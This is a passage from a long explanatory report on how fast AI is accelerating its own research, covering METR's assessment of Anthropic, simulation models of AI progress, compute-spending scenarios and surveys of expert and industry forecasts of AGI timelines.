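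METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, compute or data, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and is not confident in that conclusion. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers rather than working alone, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Employees who feel 12 times as productive

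In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's speed is different from a company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Workers can also misjudge AI's effect badly, as the programmers in METR's own trial did.

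Faster researchers don't speed up a company by the same amount, since they still need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to connect the two figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra notes that better models come from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute stays the same, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the researchers' output, so they would have to be four to nine times as productive. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times, close to what the employees reported.

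The match depends on assuming that researchers' work and compute are equally important. If researchers' work counted for a third and compute for two thirds, the productivity needed would be 8 to 27 times, and the 12 times that employees reported would prove little. The calculation also starts from METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled progress, so it can't confirm that estimate.

Two other indicators are lower. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who disagrees with some colleagues about how to interpret this increase, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their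 team's headcount. A team willing to shrink from ten people to six to keep its agents values them as if they made each person about 1.7 times as productive. The company, the tools and the question all differ from Anthropic's, but if OpenAI's researchers had felt 12 times as productive, they should have been willing to give up far more.

### What Anthropic removed, and its reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that much of that material had several plausible interpretations,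 and that readers have to trust its judgment more than they should for a question this important.

Outsiders can therefore check the 1.9 figure only partly, and the 80% hardly at all. METR's judgment is still worth taking seriously because its staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi, and the evidence changed their minds. The team was not unanimous, though. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, attributes the estimate of a doubling to most of the staff on the project.

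The assessment also covers only one company during one period. OpenAI's figures show its agents improving, but the figures measure success on tasks, not the overall pace of research, so they can't confirm that the pace has doubled there. Several forecasters have nonetheless moved their dates for more powerful AI earlier, partly because of the assessment.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints Anthropic's response, by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase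 the risks that concern METR.

METR published the assessment on November 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress could help the company with investors, and it also supports the case Anthropic was making for the whole industry to slow down. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis, including how close Anthropic is to a threshold in its safety policy. The company would cross that threshold if AI doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company's share prospectus said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Using a faster baseline than METR's would put Anthropic further from doubling it.

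## Simulations of AI research and how spending enters them

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before does not give a date for any milestone. To get dates, some forecasters write equations for how chips, researchers and AI agents combine to produce better AI, and run the equations forward on a computer. Spending affects the result because it determines how much compute the simulated company has.

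Simulations of AI research grew out of a simpler calculation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when a company could afford that much. Epoch AI later built a similar forecast from four parts: spending on training, the price of computing, progress in algorithms, and the compute that transformative AI would need. In these forecasts, algorithms improve at a rate the forecaster chooses, however capable AI becomes. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI instead takes over a growing share of research and so speeds up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested this kind of feedback in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines.

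### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project built the best-known model of this kind and explained it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The simulation repeats a loop of five steps:

1. Programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments. Extra labor helps less and less. In the default setting, four times as much coding labor produces only twice as much useful work.
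2. Code and compute together produce experiments.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, determines how much the company learns from them. A typical researcher scores 1 and the best in a thousand about 3.7.
4. The company uses what it learns to improve its algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise effective compute.
5. With more effective compute, the company trains AI that can do more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

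While AI does only a small part of the coding, the loop adds little speed. Once AI reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, human programmers no longer limit progress, which then depends mostly on compute for experiments and on research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone comes when AI's taste also matches that of the best people. In August 2026 the group added a delay for training a new model before a company can benefit from a better algorithm, and this slowed the later stages.

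Most of the numbers in these equations have not been measured well, so each forecaster gives a range for every number. The simulation draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of dates. Forecasters who use the same equations can still disagree by years. The table shows when, as of August, three members of the group expected AC to arrive, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
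|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates also reflect the forecasters' judgment. Halstead, for instance, cut the simulation's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% to allow for things the equations leave out.

### Deciding what counts as an Automated Coder

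The simulation also needs a threshold for the amount of effective compute at which AI becomes an AC. The group first set it using METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo assumed that an AC would need an 80% horizon of three years of work, then cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives this as one reason Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also come to think that horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. But it is unclear which horizon would be enough for an AC, or whether any would.

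The August update added two other ways to set the line, one of which uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster can guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have and work back to a score. But revenue is a loose measure of ability because it also depends on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

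The group prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months. The table shows how this result changes with the first two numbers.

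| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The two lowest uplifts come from METR's second trial with programmers, and Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. Even starting from 1.04 delays AC by only two years, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low start. A lasting error in the doubling time would matter more. With a doubling time of ten months instead of five, an uplift of 2 would not reach 20 until early 2030.

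For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates. That is weaker support than it seems, since Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all of them.

### What slower spending would do

Compute enters the loop twice, once for experiments and once for training. Its growth depends on how much companies spend and what they get for the money:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

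Suppose spending grows by 70% a year, about as fast as the hyperscalers' capex has grown recently, and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year (an assumed figure). Compute then grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.30 = 2.2 a year. If spending growth falls to 20%, compute still grows, but by a factor of 1.20 × 1.30 = 1.6 a year.

The effect on AI progress depends on what happens to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Before the slowdown, effective compute would therefore grow about 6.6-fold a year. The table shows how long a milestone three years away at that rate would take once spending growth falls to 20%.

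| What happens to algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| They improve as fast as before | 4.7 times | 3.7 years |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 2.9 times | 5.3 years |
| AI research doubles their pace | 14 times | 2.1 years |

The same fall in spending growth can delay the milestone by more than two years or not at all. People who expect AI to automate its own research therefore worry less about a fall in capex than people who think progress depends on compute.

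The middle row follows the reasoning of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Because time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, this assumption implies that halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth. They checked part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose versions use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Ten times as much training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was similar for both families, though it flattened somewhat at the high end.

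Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. Their equations leave out researchers, but when they added researchers, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

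Those dates start from a seven-month doubling time, which is now out of date. With a four-month doubling time, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in early 2028, about when OpenAI's projected growth slows, so the slowdown would hardly delay it. A spending cut mostly affects milestones that are still far away when the cut happens. It would also take time to have any effect, since companies have already ordered most of the equipment they will install in 2027.

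Spending growth also depends partly on AI progress, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one version of their model. They add that funding for most of the AI companies' research depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A fall in share prices could therefore slow research even while customers are buying more. The AI Futures Model group's August forecasts used compute projections from December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more capex than those projections were based on.

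### The November 2026 update

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues replaced their August forecasts. From METR's central estimates, they calculated that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the three.

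The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
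| Davidson's simplified model, if AI can keep speeding itself up without more compute | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 (median) |

In the last method, the group kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the histories that match both figures than in most of those that match November alone.

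All the forecasters concluded that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. According to the blogger thezvi, Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Thezvi thinks the update goes too far, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

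The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on its employees' self-reports, which the group admits may be too optimistic. But the methods that extend a trend assume that AI will not accelerate research any further, so their dates would be too late if it does.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR's range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, its own contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.1. A contribution of 1.2 would hardly justify forecasting SAR years earlier. The published evidence is too limited to narrow the range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Cotra, who expects rapid progress, as saying the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

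Filtering keeps the few simulated histories that happened to fit the new measurement and forecasts from them, which works only if the equations are right and just the settings were wrong. The original model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's finding contradicts that assumption. The modeling group looked for the cause of its error and tried both new settings and changes to the equations, but reached no firm conclusion.

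### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to run Epoch AI with Tamay Besiroglu, is among the best-informed people who expect AI to take longer to transform the economy. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's timeline has shortened since an earlier interview with Patel, when Erdil thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away.

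Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which a company has a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, but its AI keeps finding better ways to use them, and each improvement makes the next one easier. The company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's 2040 median is compatible with that chance of an early singularity because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

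One reason for doubt is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used company data to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace compute. In its basic model, researchers' work and compute were good substitutes. In a second model, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, neither could replace the other at all. The data on research compute and wages were too poor to settle which model is right.

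The AI Futures Model includes this limit but makes it mild. Its formula for experiments uses ρ, the kind of number economists use to describe bottlenecks, with a median of −0.155. If coding and compute start out equally important, unlimited free coding would raise the output of experiments nearly 90-fold at a ρ of −0.155, but only 1.4-fold at a ρ of −2. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured directly. In the model, AI with better research taste can also learn more from each experiment, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

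Better taste may not help if the most valuable ideas work only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between Davidson and James Tillman, gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of an idea that helps only in large models. Automated researchers with small budgets for each experiment could try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. Another limit is that some work has to happen in order, which is the subject of a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. If a training run takes three months, a million AI researchers can't learn from its result in the first week.

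### Are the returns to research high enough?

Ideas also tend to get harder to find, so a company may need more and more research effort just to keep improving at the same rate. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the extra effort from better AI outweighs this. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

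They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5 ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency, or 15 points per tenfold gain. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the middle number must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

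Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop is more than half as strong as it would need to be. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* is more pessimistic and puts the loop at a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need.

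An average over 16 ECI points could hide a recent change, and Lifland and colleagues think each point now adds more than the last. In recent polls of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift doubled from one model to a later one. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the doubling would meet the condition only if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one. The condition also covers all research effort, including compute, while the employees judged only their own work.

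The November forecast does not depend on meeting the condition, though. A company whose compute grows quickly can reach SAR without self-sustaining acceleration, and most of the group's simple extrapolations assume no further acceleration. Diminishing returns matter more for progress after SAR, and therefore for the TED-AI forecast.

### Skills outside the benchmarks

AI might also improve quickly at research tasks that computers can check and slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability narrow and the second broad. In their model, narrow capabilities alone can drive the loop, so algorithms could improve ever faster while the economic effect lags far behind. Naam found a gap between benchmark trends and real tasks at OpenAI and Google, which fits this pattern.

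Tasks that only people can do may hold back research as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better technology, which lets AI do more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that need people. If people must still do 20% of the tasks, and a 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by 0.2%, doubling the technology level would cut the share only to about 17%. Getting more research from each unit of compute does little about those remaining tasks, whose results the company still needs. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which would slow progress further.

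Much of the argument concerns data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a company can have AI produce many mathematics problems and keep those with verified answers. This is harder for work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. AI may also need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, used to share some of these doubts. He now argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers in both fields can check many of their results automatically. A critic replied that someone must first turn a vague goal into a measurable one, which is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that general methods have often come from narrow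 tests. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

Patel also paid for a study that compared the data and designs of language models from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate new examples, and an AI that can do AI research might do that too. This is a good reply for data of that kind, but a weaker one for skills such as running a hospital ward, which a company can't learn by filtering text.

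Kokotajlo answers that once AI does all the research, it will soon overcome its own limits, including its need for so many examples. That assumes the fast acceleration Erdil doubts, so it can't settle their disagreement. Their predictions for 2027 might help. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about the speed of a person.

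## What experts, forecasters and company leaders say

Most people who forecast AI rely on their own judgment rather than simulations, and several organizations collect those judgments in surveys. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for a milestone that should be easier to reach. The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly said it will happen before 2030.

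### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early poll in which experts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2016 and has since repeated it three times with nearly the same questions. It uses a stricter definition of HLMI that covers every task. The table combines the number of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* with the dates that Portfolio reported.

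| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Grace and colleagues wrote that the date from the 2023 survey, 2047, was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey, which makes the 2022 date 2060 rather than 2059. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably explains much of the change. But AI Impacts also invited a different group in 2023, researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals instead of two.

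AI Impacts writes individually to every author whose address it can find. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong views on AI risk. About 15% of those invited took part. For the latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580.

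A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the two groups for the 2023 survey. Women replied about two thirds as often as the average invitee. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier, so a representative survey might have given a slightly earlier date. The gap at the leading AI companies is more serious. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents their researchers, who now publish less at these conferences.

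Publishing research on AI doesn't make someone an expert on its future. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates. Many researchers in the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), were skeptical of the feedback loop that drives the simulations. Half of those who answered the question thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong.

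AI Impacts published its latest survey answers in September 2026, 21 months after 1,580 researchers gave them. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model grew from about one hour to about 12 hours. Some of the researchers would surely give a different date now, but nobody has surveyed them again.

### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents, chosen at random, to give years for set probabilities, and the other half to give probabilities for set years. Adamczewski (2024) published the unprocessed answers from the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table gives the medians.

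| Question | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave 2043. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given date did not reach 50% until 2063. The questions were assigned at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of the 20-year difference. One possible reason is that naming a year requires people to imagine the event happening, while people asked for a probability can answer zero. At least half of those asked for the probability that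 every occupation would be automated within ten years answered zero.

Whether the question is about tasks or occupations makes an even larger difference, 56 years in the 2024 survey, and AI Impacts does not know why. Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 survey mentioned the earlier date, for tasks, far more often. Newspaper readers therefore probably heard that researchers expected human-level machines in the 2040s, but not that the same researchers said the 22nd century when asked about occupations.

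### From separate answers to one curve

Each researcher gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To combine them, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. It need not be close to any one researcher's forecast, as an invented group of three shows:

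| | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 95% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 20% | 95% |
| Researcher C | 5% | 6% |
| Average | 40% | 67% |
| Median | 20% | 95% |

The average starts higher than the median because A is so confident, and ends lower because C is so doubtful. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers. For the automation of all occupations, the averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Many researchers were nearly certain that this would happen by 2100, and many others were nearly certain that it would not, so the average is close to few researchers' views.

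Adamczewski used the median instead and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, but is much more confident that reports should include the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

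### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can track how their views change. AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey, so a shift in its results could come partly from different people answering.

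From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor. The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did.

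The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. By 2065 it is 60%, and it passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

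The panel's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts got for HLMI more than a year before, even though the panel's milestone should be easier to reach. HLMI includes physical work and has to cost less than human workers, so anything that qualifies as HLMI would almost certainly meet the panel's milestone too. The two forecasts therefore cannot both be right, and the difference must come from who answered and how the organizers asked.

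One difference is that the panelists forecast when the panel will agree that a system meets the definition, rather than when a system first meets it. If a company released such a system in 2035 but the panelists argued until 2039 about whether it really outperformed judges and architects, the correct answer to the institute's question would be 2039. The panel could also agree too early, after an impressive release that later disappoints. This wording gives the institute a way to settle the question, but it means forecasters must predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

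Experts already disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said it existed already, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample was small and the definition much looser than the panel's. But if a fifth of a future panel said yes years before the others, a question about majority agreement would give a later date than that fifth would.

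The institute blurred a similar distinction in its first report. It had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer as one who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it, even though the second is sure that most of the panel will choose something else. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording, according to comments under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. A summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the figure as a probability.

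The panelists' shorter-range forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are hard to reconcile. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them answered each question without considering the other. Superforecasters were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028.

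The median also hides wide disagreement within the panel. In an earlier round, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. The public generally expects less than either group of forecasters. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The share at the end of 2025 was 5.7%.

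### Forecasting sites and AI forecasters

On Metaculus, the best-known public forecasting site, anyone can submit probabilities and dates, which the site combines. In early 2026, its forecast for "strong" AGI was about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), a secondhand summary. One Metaculus question, quoted in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), concerns the first general AI system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that a company kept secret would not count until the company announced it.

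People who volunteer to forecast AI tend to expect rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI called them junior AI professionals, which it acknowledged was an oversimplification, but they clearly differed from AI Impacts' sample, whose even-odds date for HLMI was 12 years later.

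AI systems now make forecasts too, and on short-term questions they are about as good as the best human forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 the professionals had been 20 points ahead.

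An AI system's accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence that it can predict when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who answers 300 questions about the next three months gets 300 results within the year and can learn from each mistake, while one who predicts AGI in 2050 gets a single result 24 years later. Next month also usually looks much like this month, so a forecaster who knows the latest news and how often such events happen will do well. A forecast for 2050 depends mainly on an assumption about whether a trend will continue, which short-term questions don't test. AI systems have also read the same published forecasts as everyone else, so their agreement with people would add little evidence. Superforecasters' long-term predictions have much the same weakness, because they earned their reputation mostly on questions with answers within a year or so.

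### What company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. According to Wladawsky-Berger, those at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI in 2026–2029. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists his date as 2027–2029. According to ABC Money, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said 2026–2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away.

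These statements are hard to compare with survey answers because the leaders rarely use a precise definition and give ranges such as 2027–2029 without a probability. Altman could agree with many of the experts on the panel if he meant that AGI was 30% likely in those years, but with very few if he meant 90%.

Company leaders also have money at stake, since investors are more likely to give them tens of billions of dollars if a world-changing product seems three years away. But they see new models months before anyone else. According to Todd, their predictions for the past 18 months were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters' were much too cautious. The leaders' financial interest is a reason to check their forecasts against other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

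### Two changes of mind in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, was at least most of a decade away. In mid-November he wrote in his essay on mathematics and AI research that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists him among many people who reconsidered their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, though Patel gave rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

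Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots usable, in which people rate a model's answers. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his estimate as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This is close to the lower end of the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give for AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

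Christiano explained part of his reasoning in a Toronto lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that the same could happen in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute for experiments, but said it also gets far more money and attention because AI companies badly want to automate it. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

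Like Patel's, this argument depends on how alike the two fields are. Christiano has also long taken the possibility of a rapid takeoff seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. Someone who already believed in the mechanism needs less evidence to conclude that it has started. Patel's change of mind is more informative because he had publicly doubted that AI would reach this point so soon.

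### Access, money and shared evidence

The views of Patel, Christiano and Lifland's group are not three independent pieces of evidence. They published within about a week of one another, shortly after METR's assessment, and draw on much of the same evidence about Anthropic and mathematics. Mother Jones described the people who worry most about AI takeover as a small world, in which Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. Even in this group, most people think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. Friends and colleagues may agree because the evidence is good, but they also read one another's drafts and share assumptions that an outsider might question.

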